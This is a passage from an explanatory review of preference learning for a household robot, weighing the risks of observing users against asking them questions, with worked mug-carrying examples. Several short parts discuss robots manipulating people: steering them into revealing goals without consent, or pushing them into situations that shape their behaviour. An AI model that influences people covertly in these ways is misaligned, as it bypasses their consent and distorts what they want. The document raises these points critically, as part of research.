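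Extra assumptions can narrow the possible rewards to one. The designer can fix the reward of one action in every state, for instance by setting the reward for standing still to zero. The robot can also identify the reward, up to a constant, by observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments. The usual approach in preference learning is to limit the reward to a few features, so the robot can't learn the false bonus for being in the hallway if that isn't one of the features.

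These assumptions can be wrong without any visible sign. Rawat and Rust warn that if the designer fixes the wrong value for the reference action, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what the person would do in other situations. This ambiguity is mostly manageable in a task with a mug, a laptop and four sensible features, but it is a much bigger problem when a neural network learns rewards directly from states and actions.

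### What people want and how well they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann found an ambiguity that observing people in more places cannot remove. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), they divide a person into a reward function and a "planner", meaning whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases. A robot sees only the actions. Suppose the user always takes the detour around the laptop:

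| What the user wants | How the user acts on it |
|---|---|
| To keep clear of the laptop | Picks the best route |
| To get close to the laptop | Always picks the worst route |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the detour regardless |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour. The first two also make the same predictions in every new home, because a person who wants the opposite of what an ordinary person wants, and always does the opposite of what they want, behaves exactly like an ordinary person.

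Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, since it only adds a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner. Explanations like the third are among the simplest of all, because they only need to describe the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that a realistic account of a person is more complex, because it also has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. Their results assume a "reasonable" programming language.

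The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity. β and the weights appear only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A designer who requires β to be positive is making an assumption about what people want or what counts as sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and no observation can supply it.

This assumption is easy to accept. People judge each other's motives and often agree, which the paper cites as evidence that people share such assumptions. Less extreme cases are harder. A user who passes close to the laptop while talking on the phone may not mind being close, or may not have noticed. Asking doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because an answer is also behaviour, and the robot still has to assume that people tend to name the option they prefer. But that is easier to believe than that people's paths across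 a room reflect their preferences.

### Overestimating how consistent people are

Even when the sign of β is right, its size may be wrong. In the example of the direct route and a slightly wider one, a single trip at β = 1 shifted the robot's odds by a factor of 2.7 and was misleading 27% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 3 shifts its odds by a factor of 20 after the same trip and becomes 95% sure of the user's preference.

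Because robots combine several kinds of evidence, this error can change which hypothesis a robot favours. If trips were the only evidence, it would only make the robot overconfident. Suppose the user has already answered a question in favour of the detour, which multiplied the odds of "keep clear" by 7.4, and then hurries along the direct route once. With the correct β, the robot still favours "keep clear" by 2.7 to 1. With β = 3 for trips, it favours "be quick" by 2.7 to 1, so one careless trip outweighs a direct answer.

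In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied how much the assumed level of human rationality, β, affects reward learning. They asked people to give feedback based on a known reward function, found the β that best explained that feedback, and used it when learning an unknown reward. They estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, because some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others.

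In simulated grid worlds, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the common default of 1 when people made many mistakes. Underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation at any β, although the robot takes longer to become confident when its estimate is low. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers to guess low when they can't measure β. A very low guess still wastes good evidence, as when PIE treated perfect button presses as almost random.

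The best β also depends on the kind of feedback and on what the person is attending to. Merker and colleagues use one set of β values for a person's first demonstrations and another for those given after the robot has named a neglected feature. β also affects which feedback a robot should ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly consistent, but comparisons were more informative when people were inconsistent, even when both kinds of feedback had the same β. An inconsistent demonstrator chooses among a huge number of trajectories, many of them uninformative, but the robot can pick two informative options for a comparison.

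Seven people then gave real feedback in a grid world where the controls were slippery during demonstrations. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations and helped especially when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone, because people answered those almost perfectly. However, the researchers had assigned the rewards that participants pursued and had deliberately made the demonstrations hard.

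Calibration also requires extra work from the person. In these experiments, a person gave 20 calibration responses for each kind of feedback before giving the five that the robot learned from. For comparisons alone, that could take almost 15 minutes. A robot meant to learn from behaviour without asking questions would first have to ask for calibration responses, unless it could estimate β and the reward together. Ghosal and colleagues mention that option but didn't test it.

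### When irrational behaviour helps and when it hurts

The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. For example, people tend to overvalue immediate rewards and overestimate their control over chance events. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality. They compared what a robot learned when it knew the person's bias with what it learned when it assumed Boltzmann noise.

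When the robot knew the bias, irrational behaviour was often more informative than perfect behaviour. In small random environments, this was true of seven of the eight biases at some strength. A simulated driving task shows why. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between two other cars however much they valued speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. The robot had to identify one of four rewards, which takes 2 bits of information:

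| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained | Match between learned and true weights (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 bits | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.8 bits | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.01 bits | 0.35 |

Random mistakes can also help a robot learn preferences. A user who never errs reveals only which route they prefer. If a user errs more often when the stakes are low, the share of trips on each route also shows how strong the preference is.

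The results were much worse when the robot assumed Boltzmann noise but the person was biased in some other way. The robot could then end up with a worse estimate of the person's preferences than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting belief. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they haven't looked far enough ahead to consider a large one. The robot infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one.

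Correcting for a person's bias can help even when the correction is inexact. In many cases, Chan and colleagues got much better results when the robot assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed Boltzmann noise. Even modelling the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than ignoring it. However, they used simulated people with one bias each, while real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered.

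*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's real and modelled behaviour can produce a very large error in the reward that the robot infers. But the proof relies on a person whose bias affects exactly the actions that the robot happened to record, which is unlikely in practice.

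Under a further assumption, they proved a reassuring limit:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 ÷ c) × (average difference between real and modelled behaviour)

The number c is larger when behaviour distinguishes sharply between similar sets of weights. The assumption is roughly that raising an option's reward never makes a person switch away from it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found simple cases that break the assumption, but many natural biases in their experiments satisfied it.

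The two papers are compatible, because a robot that treats a short-sighted person as far-sighted but noisy has made a large modelling error, and the limit then permits a large error in the reward. The limit still gives a reason to keep improving the model, since each improvement lowers the maximum error. It also assumes that a perfect model of the person would identify a unique reward, which leaves out the ambiguity described in the previous sections.

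### Habits and options nobody considered

Habits and obstacles can mislead a robot even when β is accurate. Suppose a chair blocks the direct route for a week without the robot noticing, and a user who wants to be quick takes the wider path three times a day. If the robot treats the 21 trips as independent choices with β = 1, its odds for "keep clear" reach about 1.3 billion to 1. Even a cautious β of 0.25 would give about 190 to 1. Unlike a random mistake, this error repeats on every trip, so it would be safer to count a run of identical trips as one choice, or a few.

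People also overlook available options. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues used simulated people in grid worlds to test what happens when a robot is mistaken about which options a person has. The typical mistake did no harm, because the robot still learned a reward that led to the same behaviour. Some mistakes were very harmful, and the worst occurred when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and the best option was one that only the robot thought was available. In the extreme case, the person picks the best of their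 real options, which is the worst on the robot's list, and the robot infers the opposite of what they want.

A robot can detect the problem if the person does something that isn't on its list of possible actions. The paper recommends that the robot then return to a safe default behaviour. In the peanut example, the robot gets no such warning, because buying the expensive packet was already on the list. A query avoids the problem if the person looks at both options.

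### Separating goals from beliefs

People also act on false beliefs. Suppose the user thinks the hallway is a shortcut to the desk, but a locked door blocks the far end. The robot shows the user two short clips, one of it carrying the mug into the hallway and one of it starting across the room. The user picks the hallway.

A robot that scores only what happens in each clip will infer that the user likes mugs to be in hallways. A robot that assumes the user knows about the locked door will also go wrong, because it has to find some other reason why the hallway is attractive. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a score that leaves room for the false belief:

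score of a clip = total reward during the clip + V(final state)

V is what the person expects, rightly or wrongly, to gain after the clip ends. The robot puts the scores into the usual Boltzmann formula and learns the reward and V together. It can then attribute the person's choice of the hallway to a high V there. When it plans a route, it ignores V and combines the learned reward with its own knowledge of the door.

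The robot can separate the reward along the way from the person's beliefs about where the clips end by varying the endpoints. If two clips end in the same place, V, the value the person assigns to that place, is the same for both and cancels out, so the choice depends only on the reward along the way. The robot can then use clips that end in different places to learn what the person believes about those places.

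Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 choices to get the error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would take a real person 183 hours at 44 seconds each. The test was deliberately hard, because the two clips in a pair never ended in the same place and every square had its own reward and V. Learning was faster when the clips in a pair shared an ending. Using a short list of features should reduce the number of choices further, but Marklund and Van Roy didn't test that.

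This solution works better when a robot asks about preferences than when it only observes behaviour. A clip shows the person what actually happens up to its last frame, whereas someone who sets off down a hallway is choosing based on what they expect to happen. A robot that only observes has to assume something about those expectations. Rawat and Rust note that methods that learn directly from records of behaviour, without modelling how the world works, implicitly assume that people's expectations are correct. Researchers can infer beliefs from behaviour when they already know the goal, as one study that Rawat and Rust describe did for professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. A household robot usually doesn't know the person's goal or their beliefs.

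A robot that treats a means as an end can serve its user badly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learned reward reflects what a person wants for its own sake but also gives a little weight to what they do only as a means. Optimising that reward leads to very poor results by the person's own standards. Keeping clear of the laptop may be such a means. If the user only wants to avoid spills, a robot rewarded for clearance itself will also take the detour with a sealed bottle, and might leave the mug out of the user's reach because the laptop is nearby.

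### Situations that never come up

A robot can observe choices only in situations that occur. Suppose the laptop is open on the desk for one trip in 50. At three trips a day, that happens about every 17 days. The robot needs about four such trips to learn as much as it would from one well-chosen question, so it would wait more than two months for what the user could tell it in under a minute. Rare situations are often the ones that matter most, such as a child running past while the robot carries a hot drink. The robot can ask about any situation it can show or describe.

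Observation can compensate if the reward function generalises, and there is evidence that inferred rewards can predict behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite studies in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how a treatment group would change its behaviour. They also describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. These results draw on data from many people, so situations that are rare for one person still appear often, whereas a robot learning one user's preferences has only that user's behaviour to learn from.

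### Are answers closer to what people want?

The argument so far favours asking, but people's answers can also be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. They also cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. In another study they mention, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one answer. A robot that asks about laptop clearance may therefore create part of the preference it records, particularly if the user has never thought about it before.

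Inattention is a problem too, because a person who overlooks the cheaper peanuts in a shop can also overlook the laptop in the corner of a video. A clip is a poor substitute for living with a robot, since the user doesn't hear its motor, wait for their coffee or worry about their own laptop. People may judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment. If so, one near miss could dominate the comparison of two clips, although over months the user might care more about the ten seconds that a cautious robot adds to every trip.

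Economists call what people say they want stated preferences, and what their behaviour suggests they want revealed preferences. It is hard to test which is more accurate because nobody can directly observe what a person truly prefers. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly for this reason. Researchers who ask participants for their true reward functions have to trust the answers, while those who infer them from behaviour have to trust a model of behaviour. Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning preferences, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but they then measure how well people communicate a goal they were given rather than one of their own.

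The available evidence is indirect and mixed. People's comparisons in that study were nearly perfect, which shows that they can answer accurately when they know what they are supposed to want. But in the virtual-reality study by Coroiu and colleagues, prompted ratings matched how safe people later said they had felt less closely than volunteered ratings did. So the way a robot asks can make answers less accurate, at least when later answers are the standard. Behaviour isn't clearly a better guide. People tend to want a car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves, and about 30% of the takeovers in the Q-OIL study left the robot further from finishing its task.

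None of these studies trained one robot from a person's answers and another from the same person's behaviour, then had the person live with each and choose which to keep. That would be a more convincing test. Until someone runs it, it seems reasonable to trust behaviour more for familiar activities that people do often and carefully, and answers more when the robot's role differs from the person's or the situation is rare. Someone who carries coffee past their laptop every day has probably found a distance they are comfortable with, but they may want a robot to keep a different distance.

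### What observation costs the user

Observing people doesn't interrupt them, but it can still burden them, for example when the robot behaves badly while it learns. Rawat and Rust quote a warning that poor decisions early in reinforcement learning "can lead to serious consequences when people are part of the environment". Developers can do much of the training in simulation, but only with an accurate model of the home and of the people in it. A robot that learns from pushes or takeovers also has to do something wrong before anyone will correct it. After watching people make three pizzas each, PIE would still have gone against their preferences in about a third of its actions. The user could answer a few questions before the robot touched anything, though this would not prevent every such mistake.

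Learning preferences from behaviour also reduces privacy, because it involves recording people. Jeon and colleagues write that people "leak" information about what they want, for instance by lining up their shoes at the entrance. Designers can collect this information without asking for it, whereas a user who answers a question decides what to disclose. A camera used to learn where someone keeps their mugs may also record their medicines, their visitors and how late they get up, and the visitors may not know that a robot is learning from them. People at home also need a clearer explanation than participants got in the EMPATHIC study, because the recording doesn't end after one session.

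A robot that updates its weights silently may also give the user no clear opportunity to object. A query shows which preference the robot is unsure about, and the user can reject both options or ask why it matters. The robot can also influence the behaviour it learns from. If it often leaves its charging cable across the direct route, the user will walk around the cable, and the robot may record a preference for the detour. In a related case, which Armstrong and Mindermann treat as a form of manipulation, a machine pushes people into situations where their actions serve their real preferences badly.

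A robot could reduce this problem by listing its inferences in plain language and letting the user delete them. Otherwise, if a user's chair blocks the direct route for a week in March, the robot may still be slow in June, and the user will have no way of knowing that the chair is the reason.

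## Asking only when observation is not enough

One question after the week with the chair could have spared the user months of slow deliveries. But a robot that asked about every change in routine would soon become a nuisance. As a compromise, the robot can observe by default and treat a question as an action worth taking only when its expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user. PIE also combined observed actions with explicit feedback, but its robot never had to decide whether to ask for feedback.

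### The rule, applied to the mug

A robot that follows this rule asks a question if

expected loss from acting now > price of the question + expected loss from acting on the answer

Suppose the robot is 70% sure that its user wants "keep clear". A wrong guess causes delay and annoyance equivalent to losing 60 seconds, a question takes 15 seconds, and the answer is completely reliable. If the robot acts now, the expected loss is 0.3 × 60, or 18 seconds, so it should ask. If, before asking, it sees the user carry their own mug along the slightly wider path, its confidence rises to about 86%. The expected loss falls to about 8 seconds, and the robot should act without asking. At 75% confidence, the expected loss from acting equals the 15 seconds needed for a question.

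Real answers are less reliable, which makes asking less useful. Users asked to choose between the detour and the direct route pick the one they prefer 88% of the time. If the robot follows their answers, the other 12% lose it an average of 7 seconds per question. Asking therefore saves only 11 seconds, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the robot should not ask even when it is only 70% confident. If it can offer the wide detour instead, the error rate falls to 2% and the saving rises to 17 seconds, so the robot should ask.

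Waiting can be better still. Suppose answers are reliable and the robot doesn't have to act until after the user's next coffee trip. At 70% confidence, there is a 59% chance that the trip will provide evidence for "keep clear", in which case the robot can stay silent with an expected loss of 8 seconds. Otherwise it asks, with a loss of 15 seconds. The average loss is 11 seconds, compared with 15 for asking straight away.

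### Observe first, and stop when questions stop paying

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking questions first. The paper extends the work of Palan and colleagues. Its method, DemPref, forms a starting belief from demonstrations and then asks the person to compare trajectories. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it comes, but a robot that has already seen it can choose better questions. This reasoning also applies to other evidence that the robot doesn't choose, such as everyday behaviour.

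In simulation, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as one that had seen none learned from 30 in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a task with a robot arm. More demonstrations didn't always help, and with the arm the robot learned more slowly after three than after one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give with an arm, and that several poor ones make the robot more confident of the wrong reward.

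Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the second method and the behaviour it produced, but they didn't find it significantly easier. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants spent roughly 11 minutes waiting. A realistic estimate of the burden of answering questions would include that time.

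DemPref also has a stopping rule. The robot subtracts a penalty from the information gain of each possible question and stops asking when the result is negative for every question. Questions become less informative as the robot learns, so it eventually stops.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* tested its stopping rule only on simulated people. The researchers used 100 of them to set the cost of asking so that the robot would stop at about the point where learning levelled off. With another 100, the robot stopped close to the best moment in all four tasks. This shows that the rule works once the cost is right, but the researchers based the cost on the learning curve, not on anyone's experience of answering questions.

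### Choosing what kind of feedback to request

A comparison isn't the only thing a robot can ask for. Jeon and colleagues suggested that it request whichever type of feedback has the highest expected information gain. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *INQUIRE*, a system that can also take the cost of each type into account. Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, gives the scoring rule:

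score = expected information gain ÷ log(cost)

INQUIRE assigns a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because the score divides information by the logarithm of the cost, a demonstration needs to provide only 1.9 times as much information as a thumbs-up to get the same score, even though its cost is four times as high. INQUIRE always makes a fixed number of requests, so it decides what to ask for but not whether to ask.

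In three of the four simulated tasks, a version of INQUIRE without costs requested one demonstration and then mostly comparisons. With costs, INQUIRE used more thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Averaged across the tasks, INQUIRE learned better than robots that used a single type of feedback or followed a fixed order. Its advantage was greatest when every request had to start from the same situation, because a second demonstration there would add little to the first.

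The simulated teacher always gave the best possible response, but real people are less consistent. INQUIRE also used the same β for every type of feedback, although Ghosal and colleagues found that β strongly affects which type is most informative.

INQUIRE's choice to count a demonstration as twice the effort of a comparison is also debatable. People in the earlier study by Koppol, who co-wrote INQUIRE, took less time to steer a spacecraft than to compare two landings. The ratio makes more sense for robots that are harder to control. Callaghan presents the numbers only as an example and expects the effort to depend on the task.

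### What would the answer change?

Information gain doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake. If a robot is 70% confident about which route the user prefers, asking them to choose between the detour and the direct route provides about 0.4 bits, whether the mug is full of coffee or empty. But if the mug is empty and a wrong guess wastes only 10 seconds, the expected loss from guessing is 3 seconds, and the question isn't worth asking.

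Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) address this in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* by calculating how much an answer would improve the robot's next decision:

value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − expected value of the best action now

A question has no value if the robot would do the same thing whatever the person answered. The robot first learns in simulation how good each action is under many possible preferences. While it acts, it considers pairs of actions it could ask about, such as slowing down behind another car or moving right to overtake. It works out what it would do after each possible answer and asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold.

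Twenty-two people tried the method online with a simulated car. Two other methods asked when the robot was uncertain about how good its best action was, or at random moments:

| Measure | Value of asking | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Questions repeated at consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
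| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (out of 7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

Participants rated the value-based method significantly higher than the random one on all five survey statements, but significantly higher than the uncertainty-based one only for asking at important points. The uncertainty-based method was a weak baseline because most of its questions were repeats. Its failure illustrates that a robot can be very uncertain even when it has no useful question to ask.

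The method assumes that people answer instantly. On a real road, the gap in the next lane might close before the driver has read the question. Myers and colleagues suggest predicting which questions will be valuable several steps ahead, to give people more time.

### Questions that pay off later

An answer about laptop clearance is also useful on later trips. Suppose the robot will make ten more trips and get no other evidence. At 86% confidence, the expected loss over those trips is about 82 seconds, so a 15-second question is well worth asking. Not asking becomes the better choice only above 97.5% confidence. The answer is worth much less if the job will never come up again or the user will do it anyway.

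Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present COIL, a planner that takes future tasks into account, in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*. The title refers to the problem of deciding where a company should build warehouses, each of which costs money once and can then serve many customers. Similarly, teaching a robot a skill takes effort once, and the robot can then use the skill on many similar tasks. For each task, the robot can use a skill it has, ask to learn a new one, or leave the task to the person.

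COIL first finds a low-cost plan based on its current belief about the person's preferences. It then computes how the plan would change after each possible answer to a question about the current task. It asks the question if the cost of asking plus the expected cost of the new plan is no more than the cost of the current plan.

In a test of COIL, a real arm sorted objects from a conveyor belt, and the person had preferences about how to grip each object and which bin to put it in. With the other method, C-ADL, the robot asked whenever its confidence about a preference was low.

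| Average for 20 objects | COIL | C-ADL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about preferences | 1.5 | 14 |
| Requests to learn a skill | 1 | 2 |
| Objects left to the person | 12.3 | 9.8 |
| Total cost in the researchers' units | 870 | 1,075 |

C-ADL wasted questions on objects that it then left to the person. But COIL asked few questions partly because it left more of the objects to the person. The researchers had set the cost of the person handling an object at half the cost of teaching the robot a skill, which favored this choice. In a simulated task with a higher teaching cost, COIL asked an average of 0.5 questions about preferences and left 13 of 15 jobs to the person, who might have preferred to answer a few more questions and do fewer of the jobs.

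COIL also requires the list of tasks in advance and assumes that preferences don't change. A household robot can estimate how often its user drinks coffee, but it doesn't have that list.

### Combining actions, words and questions

Many tasks begin with a vague request, which gives the robot something to go on before it observes anything. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use this in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their method, BALI, helps a person cook a meal that the robot has to identify. The person asks for something like a healthy dinner, and the two then take turns:

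1. A language model lists plausible meals and scores them against the request and the person's actions so far.
2. The robot calculates its uncertainty as a share of the maximum possible for that number of meals.
3. It compares this share with an interruption cost, which is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum.
4. If the uncertainty is greater, the robot asks the question that it expects to reduce the uncertainty most, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled.
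5. It looks a few steps ahead and takes an action that suits the likely meals.

Step 3 departs from the basic rule because the robot decides to interrupt based on its uncertainty, before checking whether any question would help. It therefore risks the same mistake as the uncertainty-based method in the driving study.

The researchers simulated 967 meals, which took an average of 23 steps to make:

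| Method | Extra steps | Share of the time the robot's best guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given only the request and possible actions | 11.4 to 13.1 | 45% to 56% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions | 3.1 to 4.1 | 75% to 79% |

(The ranges cover a smaller and a larger language model.) BALI asked an average of 1.9 questions per meal. Most of the reduction in extra steps came from combining the request with the person's actions, before any questions. The questions made the robot much better at identifying the meal but saved only about one or two further steps. Whether that justifies two interruptions depends on the cook, and a simulation can't show how annoying people would find them. Three further trials used a real robot and members of the research group, and the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to work out each step.

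BALI mainly infers the person's goal (which meal they are making) rather than their preferences about how to make it, although choosing between red and white pasta sauce is a borderline case.

### Getting an answer without asking

A robot can also learn a person's goal by creating a situation in which their next action reveals it. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*. They define a "critical decision point" as a situation in which people with different goals would take different next actions. The robot finds these points by predicting the person's next action under each possible goal and measuring how much the predictions differ.

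Suppose the person is making either a salad or a stew, which share many ingredients. The robot fetches the shared ingredients and leaves the more specific steps to the person. Soon the person has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and the robot learns which dish it is. Fetching shared ingredients is also unlikely to be wasted effort if the robot has guessed the wrong dish.

In simulations of 30 recipes averaging 18.7 steps, this method led to 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that took the actions it expected to be most informative and 11.0 for one that acted on its best guess from observation. The simulated people made no mistakes and never changed their minds.

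The person doesn't have to answer a question, and if they were going to add the kale at that point anyway, the method adds almost no work for them. But the count of extra steps gives equal weight to the person's work and the robot's. It doesn't show whether the person took more of the decisive steps or had to take them sooner than they wanted. The study didn't measure workload, and one of the researchers played the cook in the two cooking trials with a real robot.

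In the mug example, the robot could bring the coffee as far as the laptop and let the user carry it from there. The robot would learn how much clearance the user likes, but the user would have done part of its job. If carrying it took the user longer than 15 seconds, a question would have been less of a burden, though this burden is easy to overlook because the robot never asked anything.

Unlike a question, steering also gives the user no clear chance to refuse. Ghose and colleagues used the same approach in a game of hide-and-seek, where a robot steered a hider into revealing a secret strategy. With real robots and a researcher controlling the hider, the steering robot took 27 time steps to catch the hider, compared with 51 for a robot that simply gave chase. Because the method works even on an opponent, it doesn't depend on the person's consent, so a home robot that uses it should tell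 its user. Ghose and colleagues present steering as a complement to conversation, and it could help people who can't easily speak or are busy talking to someone else.

### Who sets the price?

All the systems that weigh a question against a price leave the price to the designer:

| System | What represents the price | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| DemPref | A cost subtracted from information gain | Tuned on simulated people so that questions ended when learning levelled off |
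| INQUIRE | 5 to 20, depending on the type of feedback | Assigned as an example |
| Myers and colleagues | The minimum value a question must have | Tuned to produce the desired number of questions |
| COIL | 20 for each question in simulation, compared with 80 for doing the task | Assumed |
| BALI | A cost that falls as time passes since the last question | Assumed maximum and minimum |

The time penalty assigned to a question can matter more than the rest of the method. If a wrong guess wastes 60 seconds and answers are reliable, a mug-carrying robot that counts a question as 5 seconds lost asks whenever it is less than 92% sure. At 25 seconds, it asks only when it is less than 58% sure. Above 30 seconds, it never asks about a single trip, because even a coin toss loses only 30 seconds on average. The comparisons in the study by Shankar and colleagues took 44 seconds each, which would exceed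 that limit.

The right penalty for asking also varies with the person and the moment. A question may take only a few seconds while the user waits for the kettle, but be much more disruptive while they are on the phone or need to concentrate on a hot pan. BALI accounts for how recently the robot last asked, but none of the penalties in these experiments depended on what the person was doing.

A robot could try to learn how much its questions burden the user, for instance by raising its estimate when the user ignores a question or answers impatiently. COIL already makes a similar adjustment when teaching fails. After the arm failed to learn to pick up a shiny white mug, COIL lowered its estimate of the chance of success and left the mugs to the person, while C-ADL kept asking for more lessons. But COIL treats the burden of a question as fixed.

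*Here's What I've Learned*, a 2022 paper on questions that reveal what a robot has learned, points out that people may find a robot's most informative questions arbitrary and misleading. If a user has twice told a robot to keep clear of a laptop and it then asks about another route close to the laptop, the user may conclude that it wasn't listening. The robot may only be checking how much clearance is enough, but the user could lose confidence in it or start teaching it again from the beginning.

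### Confident robots don't ask

Even with the right penalty for asking, the rule fails if the robot's belief is wrong, because the robot uses that belief to calculate the value of asking. Suppose it starts at even odds and sees the user take the slightly wider path once. With β = 1, its confidence rises to 73%, the expected loss from acting is 16 seconds, and it should ask. If it wrongly assumes β = 3, its confidence rises to 95%, it calculates an expected loss of 3 seconds, and it does not ask.

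The result is worse in the week with the chair. After 21 detours, even a robot with a cautious β of 0.25 estimates the expected loss at about a third of a second. That is less than any reasonable estimate of the burden of a question, so the robot doesn't ask. The user cannot tell whether it is silent because it is wrong or because it has understood.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, a framework that combines questions before an action with corrections after it. The agent asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, acts on preferences stored in a memory for that user, and updates the memory if the user objects to the result. In tests on handling objects and shopping online, PAHF learned substantially faster than versions with no memory or with only one of the two kinds of feedback.

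Answers to questions and user corrections catch different errors. A question helps when the robot is uncertain about a preference. If the preference has changed, the robot may still be confident in the old one and not ask, so only a correction will reveal the error. But users may never mention a small problem, such as coffee that arrives a few seconds late every day.

Designers could also have the robot ask occasionally even when its confidence is high. One 15-second question every 50 trips adds an average of 0.3 seconds per trip. If a wrong guess wastes 60 seconds per trip and would otherwise go uncorrected for all 50 trips, asking saves time on average when the robot has more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong.
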